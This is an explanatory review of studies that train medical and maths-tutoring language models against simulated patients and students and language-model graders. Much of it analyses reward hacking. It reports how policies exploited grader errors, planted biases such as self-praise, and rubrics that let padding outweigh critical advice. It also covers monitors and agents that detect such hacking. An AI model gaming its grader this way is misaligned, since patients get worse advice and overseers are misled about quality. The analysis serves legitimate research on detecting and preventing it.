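### How PEARL checked its simulated students

In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter maths tutor on a more complex simulated student. The simulator breaks each problem into pieces of knowledge and records which ones the student has mastered. A separate profile sets the student's activeness, perseverance, comprehension, expression and attention. The simulator picks a behaviour, such as trying a step or asking for help, then writes a reply to match. It updates the mastery record as the lesson goes on.

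A grader reads the dialogue and scores it on eight qualities: accuracy, not leaking the answer, completeness, mental load, guiding questions, encouraging reflection, adapting to the student and emotional support. The tutor's reward depends on these scores, not on a test of the student, and an unfinished lesson gets no reward. Chang and colleagues convert each score into a separate advantage before averaging them, so a quality can't dominate just because its scores vary more, as engagement did in Olukola and Rahimi's mixed reward.

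They checked the simulated student in several ways. Simulated students with higher ability settings answered more accurately. The simulator also wrote the student's next reply in 1,000 real tutoring conversations, and experts judged whether each reply was real or simulated. They were right 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 63.3 and 65.3 per cent for two older simulators. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the replies were hard but not impossible to tell from real ones. This check covers only a single reply and gives little evidence about whether a student would understand the lesson.

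Training showed that the simulated students were too patient with long lessons. When reinforcement learning began, the grader's average score rose from 81.5 to 88.6, but dialogues grew from 6.8 to 16.7 rounds. Chang and colleagues had to add a penalty for extra turns, which brought the length back to 6.9. Many real students would have stopped answering long before round 16, and the profile's settings for perseverance and attention evidently did not discourage long lessons enough.

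They also tested the finished tutor on the two older simulators. Scores are the average of the grader's ratings.

| Simulated student | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL's own | 79.6 | 92.9 | 13.3 |
| From MathDial | 82.3 | 93.3 | 11.0 |
| From SocraticLM | 78.6 | 93.5 | 14.9 |

These results are evidence that the tutor did not learn a trick that works only on PEARL's student, since its gains should then have shrunk with the other two. But all three students are language models. They process every message, they show no fatigue unless instructed to, and the lesson stays in their input. A tutor that exploits these shared features will do well with all three.

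We can write the gain measured with simulator i as g + c + dᵢ, where g is the gain the same grader would find with real students, c is the error common to all the simulators, and dᵢ is the error specific to simulator i. The three gains are within 4 points of each other, which suggests that the dᵢ differ only modestly. The gains average about 13 points, but this could mean that g is 12 and c is 1, or that g is 1 and c is 12. A test with real students would distinguish these cases, but adding another language-model student wouldn't.

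The grader is another shared source of error. The scores for PEARL's own student are identical to those the training grader gave in another of the study's experiments, so the researchers apparently changed the student but kept the grader.

In blind comparisons of complete dialogues, human teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model 64 per cent of the time and the original 31 per cent of the time. They preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor by 52 to 38 per cent. Their preference for the trained tutor over the original makes it less likely that the tutor had only learned to score well with its grader, but they judged the dialogues, not students' later work.

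### Patients built from medical records

A simulated patient needs facts that the model must ask for. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model partly on simulated patients whose symptoms and history came from real, de-identified records. Each patient also has a social background and a personality inspired by the Myers–Briggs types. For example, an extroverted patient asks about treatment, and one who is short of money resists expensive options. These rules are the designers' assumptions about patients, and a policy trained on them will adapt to those assumptions.

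The team found that small models simulated patients poorly. Their replies gave away information that the doctor was supposed to elicit and contradicted the patient's record, and they ended the conversation too early or not at all. The team therefore divided the work among three modules. The first writes replies that fit the patient's personality, the second checks them against the record, and the third determines when the consultation is over.

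One of the simulator's main quality scores measures how closely its replies match the record. This score fell when the team gave personalities to patients played by DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, and the team treated the drop as noise. Accurate patients make training more stable, but real patients misremember doses and deny drinking. If simulated patients always tell the truth when asked the right question, training does little to reward a model for checking their answers against other evidence.

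During training, a second model reads the conversation so far and writes a rubric for the next reply, and a grader scores the reply against it. *Baichuan-M2* filters out fragments in which the simulated patient repeats itself, the dialogue runs too long, or the patient starts acting as the doctor. Frightened or forgetful patients also repeat themselves, so removing long and repetitive conversations gives the model less practice with them.

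The team evaluated the model mainly on HealthBench, where it beat the other open models they tested. Physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria, but it scores written replies and doesn't measure patient outcomes.

### Rewarding each question to a patient

Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Doctor-R1*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question a patient played by another language model, which starts with a clinical scenario. A grader scores every turn on eight qualities, including safety, the usefulness of the questions and empathy. The reward for a turn is

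−1 if the reply is unsafe,

−0.75 if it is safe but the reasoning or the medical facts fail,

a weighted sum of the eight scores otherwise.

At the end, the model gets 1 for the correct diagnosis, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The negative scores prevent a warm tone from compensating for dangerous advice, but only if the grader detects the danger. Lai and colleagues describe the grader's judgments as proxies that can't replace human expertise.

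After training, the model's diagnostic accuracy on MAQuE, a benchmark of multi-turn consultations, rose from 49 to 60 per cent. Its empathy score rose much more, from 43.2 to 93.8, while its score for how much relevant ground its questions covered rose only from 33.5 to 38.5. Increasing the number of simulated patients to 100,000 improved the benchmark results, but a language model plays these patients, so adding more of them brings new cases without supplying the human traits that such models lack.

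Five people without medical training compared the model's conversations with those of other models and preferred it on clarity, empathy and two other qualities. Two physicians rated its clinical skill as comparable to that of much larger models. All seven judged conversations with a simulated patient, and Lai and colleagues say the model is unsuitable for direct clinical use.

### A chatbot that explains hospital notes

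In *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, Jang, Tran and colleagues used a reward closer to the goal of patient understanding. Their NoteAid-Chatbot, a 3-billion-parameter model, explains the notes that patients receive when they leave hospital. In training, GPT-4o-mini played the patient, talked to the chatbot for up to 20 turns, and then took a multiple-choice quiz about the note. The chatbot's reward was the share of questions the simulated patient answered correctly.

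Training shortened the average reply from 169 tokens to 31. Jang and colleagues suggest that extra detail confused the simulated patient and lowered its quiz score. Shorter and simpler replies could help many real patients, but they can also leave out important warning signs. In one of the study's examples, a patient who has had a double lung transplant asks when to return to hospital. Before reinforcement learning, the model's long answer included chest pain, severe bleeding and increasing shortness of breath. Afterwards, it mentioned only a temperature of 101 °F or higher and signs of infection.

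Such replies leave out information that matters to a patient who develops chest pain at home, though the researchers describe the loss as minimal. The quiz may not have asked about chest pain, so the omission didn't lower the reward. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini may have used its own training to answer correctly that chest pain needs urgent care. The second case would be simulator exploitation, since a real patient may depend on the chatbot for that warning. The study doesn't distinguish between the two.

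The evaluation could easily miss the omission. It counts the required topics that each reply mentions, such as medication or when to return to hospital, and divides the count by the logarithm of the reply's length. The average score rose from 0.195 to 0.291, a factor of 1.49. If the number of topics stays the same, cutting a reply from 169 tokens to 31 raises the score by about the same factor (log 169 / log 31), so the whole improvement could come from brevity. A reply also gets the same credit for giving one reason to return to hospital as for giving ten.

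In this study, unlike the chess, maths and consultation studies, people learned from the trained system and then took a test. Thirteen university students played patients and chatted for 15 minutes with an educator who could see a note that they could not. The four taught by the chatbot scored 71.9 per cent on average, compared with 65.0 per cent for the five taught by non-experts and 75.0 per cent for the four taught by an expert. Each note had five to ten questions, so two or three more correct answers across the chatbot's four students would account for their lead over the non-experts' group. Jang and colleagues considered the groups too small for a significance test. None of the students had been ill with the condition in the note, and they took the test as soon as the chat ended.

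### The same explanation a week later

Yang and colleagues leave retention and forgetting to future work, and Chang and colleagues say their simulator doesn't model long-term learning. A worked example with invented numbers shows how these omissions affect training.

A simulated student and a human student both start out able to solve 30 per cent of equations like 3(x − 4) = 18. Each reads a tutor's explanation that the 3 multiplies both terms in the brackets, which gives 3x − 12 = 18. They take a test of similar equations immediately afterwards and again a week later.

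| Learner | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated student, with the lesson in its input | 80% | 80% |
| Simulated student, with the lesson removed | 30% | 30% |
| Human student | 80% | 50% |

A week's delay after the lesson does not affect what the simulated student knows. Its parameters are fixed, so everything it gained is in the text of the lesson, and it has either all of that text or none of it. A human student would remember part of the lesson after a week.

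Forgetting harms training mainly because it lowers some scores more than others. Suppose the tutor could instead give the same explanation and then mix bracket equations with other kinds, so that the student has to recognize when the method applies. Right after this lesson, the simulated student and the human student both solve 70 per cent. A week later, the simulated student still solves 70 per cent, but the human solves 65 per cent. Rohrer and Taylor's college students showed a similar pattern.

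If GRPO compares one dialogue of each kind, the simulated scores of 80 per cent for the plain explanation and 70 per cent for the mixed practice give them advantages of +1 and −1. The human scores after a week, 50 and 65 per cent, would reverse the signs. A developer could program the simulated student to forget, but subtracting 30 points from both scores would leave the order unchanged. The simulated student would have to forget what it learned from the plain explanation faster than what it learned from the mixed practice, and the developer could find out how much faster only by testing real students after a delay.

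## Errors by the model that grades medical answers

A simulated patient can converse with the model, but something still has to score the model's replies. In *Baichuan-M2* and *Doctor-R1*, a second language model scored them. If that grader credits a reply with advice the reply doesn't contain, making the simulated patient more realistic won't correct the mistake.

### From a rubric to a reward

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey. Desirable criteria carry positive points and undesirable ones carry negative points. The score is

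score = points of all criteria met / total positive points.

Mahmoud and colleagues define the training reward slightly differently, so that a reply also earns points for leaving out undesirable content:

reward = (points of desirable criteria met + points of undesirable criteria avoided) / total points, ignoring minus signs.

An invented rubric for the woman with the tight chest shows how this works.

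| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Warns that the cause could be her heart | 5 | Met | Met |
| Asks whether she is breathless | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends an antacid as the treatment | −7 | Avoided | Avoided |

Reply A gets a reward of (10 + 5 + 7)/25, or 0.88, and reply B gets (5 + 3 + 7)/25, or 0.60. The HealthBench formula gives them 15/18 and 8/18, so both formulas rank A higher. (In the data that Mahmoud and colleagues used to measure grader error, every criterion had positive points, so the reward was simply rubric coverage, the share of the points earned.)

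Suppose the grader counts reply B's warning about her heart as telling her to call an ambulance. Reply B's reward rises to 1.00. If GRPO compares these two replies, it now makes the worse one more likely.

### Grader error and faults in the rubric

*Grader error* here means giving credit for a criterion that the response does not meet. Graders also fail to credit criteria that a response does meet, but a policy can't raise its reward by producing more responses that are graded this way.

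A rubric can also be at fault, even when the grader marks every criterion correctly. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted one clinical error at a time, such as a dose a hundred times too high, into otherwise unchanged answers to HealthBench questions. The original and altered answers most often got the same score. With ties counted as half a win, the original won 59.9 per cent of the comparisons, while chance would give 50. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment in about 80 per cent of their reviews.

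Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues switched to two other graders, which suggests that the rubrics are the main cause. No grader can deduct points for a wrong dose if no criterion covers the dose.

The two problems overlap when a criterion is very general, because it leaves more room for grader error. "Contains no medical errors" covers a wrong dose, but the grader has to identify the error without being given the correct dose. In a separate test with pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, the choice of grader mattered much more with a generic rubric than with one that listed specific facts.

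### Training with a weak and a strong grader

To measure grader error during training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions. One copy learned from marks given by GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and relatively weak grader, and the other from marks given by GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger but costs much more to run. The training was otherwise identical. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the marking, but their own marks were not used in the reward.

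Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 per cent of criteria and the strong grader on 92.1 per cent. The weak grader wrongly gave credit on 10.3 per cent of all criteria, and the strong one on 4.8 per cent.

These rates understate how many of the credits are wrong. Suppose the panel finds that an answer meets 30 criteria out of 100. The weak grader misses about 7 of those and wrongly credits about 10 others. It therefore gives about 33 credits, nearly a third of which are wrong. For the strong grader, the same calculation gives about 15 per cent.

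During training, the researchers compared the policy's answers to 300 test questions at checkpoints 25 steps apart. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the training grader credited now but had not credited at the previous one. The *exploitation rate* is

weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

If the grader newly credits criteria worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 78 of those points, the rate is 39 per cent.

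| Grader used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the strong grader, the medical rate stayed close to what the grader's ordinary errors would produce, but with the weak grader it climbed well above that level. By the end, most of the weight newly credited by the weak grader was for criteria that the panel unanimously rejected. Starting from larger models didn't help, since the rate also began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

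A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was learning to exploit the grader. When genuine improvements run out, mistaken credits make up a larger share of new credits even if they are no more frequent. The total rewards from the panel and the weak grader are better evidence. The panel's reward for the weak-grader policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 but had fallen to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak grader's reward kept rising until the end or very near it.

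HealthBench scores, which came from a separate grader, GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. The weak-grader policy's score rose from 0.2143 before training to a peak of 0.2925 at step 200, then fell to 0.2773 by step 450. By these figures, it lost about a fifth of its gain, slightly less than the quarter that Mahmoud and colleagues report. The strong-grader policy reached 0.3190 at step 350 and then stayed roughly level. The weak-grader policy still scored higher on this benchmark at step 450 than before training, so the mistake was to continue past step 200. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so we don't know how much the turning point would vary between runs.

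### Three kinds of mistaken credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 mistaken credits from all their main runs into three kinds. The clinical examples here are invented.

| Kind of error | Share of errors (%) | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met requirement | 36.0 | Tells the patient to stop ibuprofen and have a kidney test | "Stop taking the ibuprofen." |
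| Implied content treated as stated | 34.6 | States that the drug can harm an unborn baby | "Talk to your doctor about this drug if you are planning a family." |
| Loose match | 29.4 | Tells the patient to go to an emergency department today | "It would be sensible to get medical advice about this." |

In most errors of the first kind, a criterion had two requirements and the grader enforced only one. This pattern accounted for almost a third of all mistaken credits. Rubric writers could prevent many of these errors by putting each requirement on its own line. Separate lines wouldn't fix loose matching, because it can happen even with a single plain requirement.

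The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policies apparently produced more answers of the kinds that the graders already misjudged, rather than new kinds. One language model explained each error and another sorted the explanations, so the percentages also depend on their judgments.

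### How reliable the panel is

All these figures depend on the panel being the better judge, and the panel itself consists of language models. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the graders against medical experts on about 3,200 marked criteria. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the criteria that experts passed and those they failed, and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong training grader 80.2 and the weak one 76.3.

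By this measure, the strong grader is as good as the panel, and the weak one is only about four points worse. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of criteria. This is a different measure from macro-F1, but the panel members often differ from experts, so their close agreement with each other suggests that they share some errors.

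Mahmoud and colleagues count a credit as mistaken only when all three models on the panel reject it, and they call the resulting rates lower bounds. They are right if the panel rarely rejects a criterion that a physician would accept. The check against experts doesn't show whether this is true for the trained policies' answers, because it used answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against either grader.

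Physicians' marks aren't a perfect standard either. On 52 HealthBench cases examined in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), which adapts the benchmark for Japan, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 against physicians' marks on a similar measure with a maximum of 1. The physicians scored only 0.728 against each other. Physicians can evidently disagree in good faith about some criteria, and choosing a better grader can't remove that disagreement.

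### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Running three expensive models on every criterion at every checkpoint costs a lot. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a measure that uses only the policy and the rubric, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the policy found each answer when it could see the rubric and when it could see only the question. The gap is the average, per token, of

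log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric.

Suppose the policy gives the tokens of such an answer a typical probability of 0.40 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. The gap is ln 0.25 − ln 0.40, or about −0.47. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.35, the gap shrinks to about −0.13. A gap near zero means that the policy already tends to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

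This is useful because the policy wrote much better answers when it could see the rubric. Before training, the panel gave the medical answers 0.75 when the policy had seen the rubric and 0.25 when it hadn't. Answers written with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-grader run, so the comparison didn't deteriorate as the policy changed.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak graders, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, while the training reward showed no sign of a problem. Across three sizes of medical policy, stopping when the gap was smallest lost at most 0.13 per cent in panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The gap was therefore a good guide to when to stop, but using it brought only a small improvement in these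 runs.

The gap can't show which criteria the grader is misjudging. It also can't show whether the rubric omits something, because it compares the policy with the policy's own attempt to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking even though graders that weren't given the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

### Planting a bias in the grader

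Since nobody has a perfect set of marks, it is hard to tell how much harm a particular grader bias does. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two graders. One marks the answer against the rubric, and the other checks only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The reward is

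reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The researchers record the two parts separately but train the policy on the sum.

An answer with a rubric score of 0.7 and no self-praise gets a reward of 0.7, but an answer with a rubric score of 0.3 gets 0.8 if it ends by declaring that it has fully met the patient's needs. Training therefore favours the second answer.

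Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on HealthBench and on a set of general instruction-following tasks, and tried four biases on each. They dated the start of hacking to the point where the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. Because any exact threshold is arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the most frequent result.

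| Training on HealthBench | Hacking began (step) | Odds ratio | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 42.8 |
| Rubric score only | – | – | 47.4 |
| Bonus for good wishes | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Bonus for stock phrases such as "feel free" | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

Each of the three biases removed most or all of the improvement that clean training brought. Self-praise did by far the most damage, leaving the policy 6.7 points below where it started, even though the policy began exploiting it much later than the other two. A late start to hacking therefore doesn't mean the harm will be small.

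The fourth bias, towards a particular layout, did not lead to hacking on HealthBench. On the instruction-following tasks, hacking began at step 116 for stock phrases, 301 for layout and 478 for self-praise, and never began for good wishes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy did not learn to exploit two of the eight biases because the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those tasks.

### Why a policy finds some biases sooner

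The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers early in training. Wang and colleagues compared good answers, those with rubric scores above 0.5, with the rest over the first 60 steps. If 20 per cent of the good answers and 10 per cent of the rest contain the feature, the odds are 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio is 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in the lower-scoring answers.

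In general, the lower the ratio, the later hacking began. Wang and colleagues offer a plausible reason. When good wishes often appear in good answers, training reinforces them along with the medical content. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, so rewarding quality initially discouraged it. This might also help explain why self-praise did so much harm once the policy adopted it, though the experiment didn't test that.

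The pattern comes from six runs and doesn't always hold. Stock phrases on the instruction-following tasks had the highest ratio, 1.09, but hacking there began later than in two of the medical runs. The size of the bonus also matters. Hacking with stock phrases on HealthBench began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0.

How often a policy produces a behaviour that exploits a flaw and how often the grader accepts that behaviour both matter. In maths experiments, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026, *Which Loopholes Get Found?*) could predict which flaw a policy would exploit first by multiplying these two rates.

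### Planted and natural biases

CHERRL gives stronger causal evidence than the experiment with weak and strong graders, because its clean and biased runs on HealthBench differ only in the bonus, while two ordinary graders differ in many ways. The results show that bias in the grader alone can stop a medical model from improving, or make it worse, while its reward rises.

The CHERRL experiments don't show how common or how strong such biases are in real graders. A bonus of half the rubric's full range, given every time, is a much clearer target than most natural preferences. Natural biases also come in combinations, but Wang and colleagues planted only one at a time. CHERRL's biases concern style, whereas the mistakes that Mahmoud and colleagues found were mostly about content, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement. A developer therefore can't use the steps at which hacking began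 to predict how long an ordinary grader will remain safe.

The "clean" rubric score also has natural bias, since it comes from another language model, Qwen3.5-27B. Two of the researchers checked it by hand at 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the model's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agreement is reasonable, but the sample is small and both researchers had helped design the experiment.

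### Spotting the change in training records

Planted biases also allow a fair test of methods for detecting reward hacking, because the researchers know roughly when the hacking began. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent that reads the questions, answers, rubrics and total rewards from training, but not the separate rubric score. The agent compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and then narrows down when the change began.

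In five of the six runs where hacking occurred, the agent's estimate was within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, where a layout spread gradually, it was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor, which looked at three answers from each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed the hacking in all three medical runs. A line inviting the patient to ask more questions looks harmless until it starts to appear in most answers.

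The reported test included only runs with hacking, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate. That rate matters in medicine, where a phrase can become more common because it is good advice. If a policy begins telling more patients with chest pain to call an ambulance, the agent would have to distinguish that improvement from a new way to exploit the grader.

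## Checklists that let extra advice outweigh the critical decision

Most rubric rewards are weighted sums, so an answer that misses the critical decision can make up the lost points with minor advice, even when the grader marks every criterion correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical training, calls this *compensation*.

Suppose the rubric for the woman with the tight chest has ten criteria. Telling her to call an ambulance is worth 10 points, and nine extras are worth 5 points each, for a total of 55. Three of the extras are about the emergency: warning her that the cause could be her heart, telling her not to drive, and telling her not to stay alone. The other six are general advice, such as which foods cause heartburn and how antacids differ.

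Reply A tells her to call an ambulance and includes the three emergency extras. Reply B includes all nine extras but never mentions an ambulance.

| Reply | Weighted sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| A: ambulance and three emergency extras | 25/55 = 0.45 | 25/55 = 0.45 |
| B: nine extras, no ambulance | 45/55 = 0.82 | 30/55 = 0.55 |

In the last column, the ambulance and the emergency extras form one group, worth 25 points, and the general advice forms another, worth 30. A reply gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Reply B now earns nothing for its emergency extras because it leaves out the ambulance. It still scores higher than Reply A, but its lead shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09. Reply A would score higher only if the emergency group were worth more than half the points.

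A reply that met all ten criteria would score 1.0 by either method, so neither method rewards leaving out the ambulance. But some points are much easier to earn than others. Listing foods that cause heartburn takes no clinical judgement, whereas recognizing which patients need an ambulance does, and a small model often gets that wrong. Training can therefore raise the reward fastest by adding the easy points.

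### Higher coverage, worse decisions

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested whether this happens in practice by training Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions from RubricHub, a public dataset whose rubrics were generated by language models. It ran the training three times and scored the results on HealthBench in two ways.

*Rubric coverage* was the score on the criteria that HealthBench lists for each conversation. *Appropriateness* was the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on. These measure whether the reply makes the right decision for the person, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. Training used neither set, but the coverage criteria resemble the training rubrics because both list specific points for one conversation.

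Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. A model with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. If we use appropriateness as a measure of the target, this is reward hacking even by Skalse and colleagues' strict definition.

One HealthBench user writes only "My baby has a fever." Under the first of two physician-written criteria, the reply should recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. Under the second, it should ask for the details that decide whether this is an emergency, such as the baby's age, or say what to do in each likely case. The trained policy wrote 10,890 characters and failed both criteria. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call 911.

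When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model every 50 steps, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first test. Stopping the training of Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader policy at step 200 would have kept most of its gains, but here training would have had to stop within the first few dozen steps to avoid the drop.

### What the reward pays for

The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

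Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by only 0.3, since no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1, so the effects of the needless test and the deletion are too small to distinguish from noise. If the effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice but names one more relevant item would score 6.4 points higher than the original.

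### Length, the KL penalty and the grader

The trained policy also wrote answers four times as long as before, so compensation is only one possible explanation. The researchers therefore kept the weighted sum and changed other parts of the training.

| Training with a weighted sum | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
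| Standard training | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weak KL penalty (0.01) | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty (0.04) | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Halving the limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. The researchers' conclusion that length is not the cause is a little too strong, because 6,800 characters is still more than twice the untrained model's average, and the experiment didn't test answers as short as that average.

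Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. Even a large increase may not be enough when there are many extras. In the invented rubric, for example, replies A and B would tie at 0.60 if the ambulance were worth 30 points.

The strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, so the gain in coverage shrank from 5.5 points to 1.8. The weak penalty also removed most of the coverage gain, but appropriateness stayed low.

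The size of the measured loss depends heavily on which model grades the answers. Appropriateness fell by 28.1 points under DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the grader used in the table, by 19.3 under GPT-5.6 Luna, and by only 8.2 under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training grader. This disagreement suggests that grader error also plays some part. Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria before training, and on nearly half afterwards.

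### ProRubric

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, changes how the reward combines the criteria. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out dangerous causes, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group as a short description of what a good answer achieves. During training, the grader passes or fails each group as a whole, and each group has the combined weight of its criteria.

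This changes what the policy gains from each improvement. Under a weighted sum, raising the chance of meeting a criterion pays at a fixed rate, the criterion's share of the total weight. With groups, if the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate is

(group's weight / total weight) × chance of meeting all the other criteria in the group.

Suppose a policy mentions the ambulance 20 per cent of the time and each of the nine extras 90 per cent of the time. Under the weighted sum, mentioning the ambulance raises the expected reward by 10/55, or 0.18. Grouping increases this gain to 25/55 × 0.9³, or 0.33, because the ambulance is usually the only item missing from its group. The gain from each emergency extra falls from 0.09 to 0.07, but the gain from each piece of general advice rises from 0.09 to 30/55 × 0.9⁵, or 0.32, because the rest of that group is often complete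 too. Grouping rewards finishing any group, whether or not it contains the critical decision.

ProRubric also ends each description with a *failure clause*, which names something that fails the group whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. In the edits made before training, ProRubric reduced the reward for naming an item from 7.3 points to 2.2 and made the needless test lower the score by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered the score by only 2.2. One possible reason is that many of the unedited answers already failed the group containing that advice, so deleting it could not lower the group's score further.

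One training rubric shows both the method and its limits. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorts 32 criteria into four groups.

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the emergency | 59 |
| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

An answer that misses the emergency but passes the other three groups scores 174/233, or 0.75, while one that passes only the emergency group scores 0.25. The failure clauses can also be harsh. The emergency group fails if the answer doesn't tell the patient to avoid eating and drinking, so an answer that clearly sends the patient to hospital could still get no credit for that group. A language model writes these clauses, and the automatic checks cover their structure but not their medical accuracy.

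### How much grouping recovers

The researchers compared ProRubric with simpler ways of combining the same criteria. In one, they grouped the criteria without rewording them. In another, the grader read the whole checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
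| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. This is the best evidence that compensation causes part of the loss. ProRubric recovered 10.8 points and also raised coverage. Its answer to the parent of the feverish baby met both criteria and was about half as long as the weighted-sum policy's answer.

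Whether the groups have to be all-or-nothing is less clear. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), and so did the single overall score, which uses no groups. In all these versions, the grader no longer scores each criterion separately. ProRubric's extra steps helped more clearly in science, where it recovered 7.5 points of appropriateness and the simpler methods recovered at most 3.2.

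With ProRubric, the appropriateness score was still 17.3 points lower than the untrained model's. The researchers attribute the gap to summing scores across groups, which still rewards added material, and the answers still averaged 9,800 characters. They also note that the untrained model isn't ideal, since it scored high on appropriateness by giving cautious answers that left out most of what the coverage criteria asked for. Adding the weak KL penalty to ProRubric gave a more balanced result, with coverage 3.9 points higher than the untrained model's and appropriateness 6.1 points lower.

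Supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method, matched ProRubric's coverage at about 35 and did much better on appropriateness, reaching 66.3. It used answers released with RubricHub, each chosen from six candidates for its rubric score. But it lowered the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely changed it. The result suggests that the rubrics can identify good answers, and that the harm comes from optimizing a policy against their weighted sum.

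### Criteria missing from the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal earlier in 2026 but explained it differently. They argue that rubrics omit many of the ways an answer can go wrong, so even a grader that applies them perfectly will reward worse answers.

Three panel models compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader and from the untrained model on 500 questions. When they could see the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 per cent, and they also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

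| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
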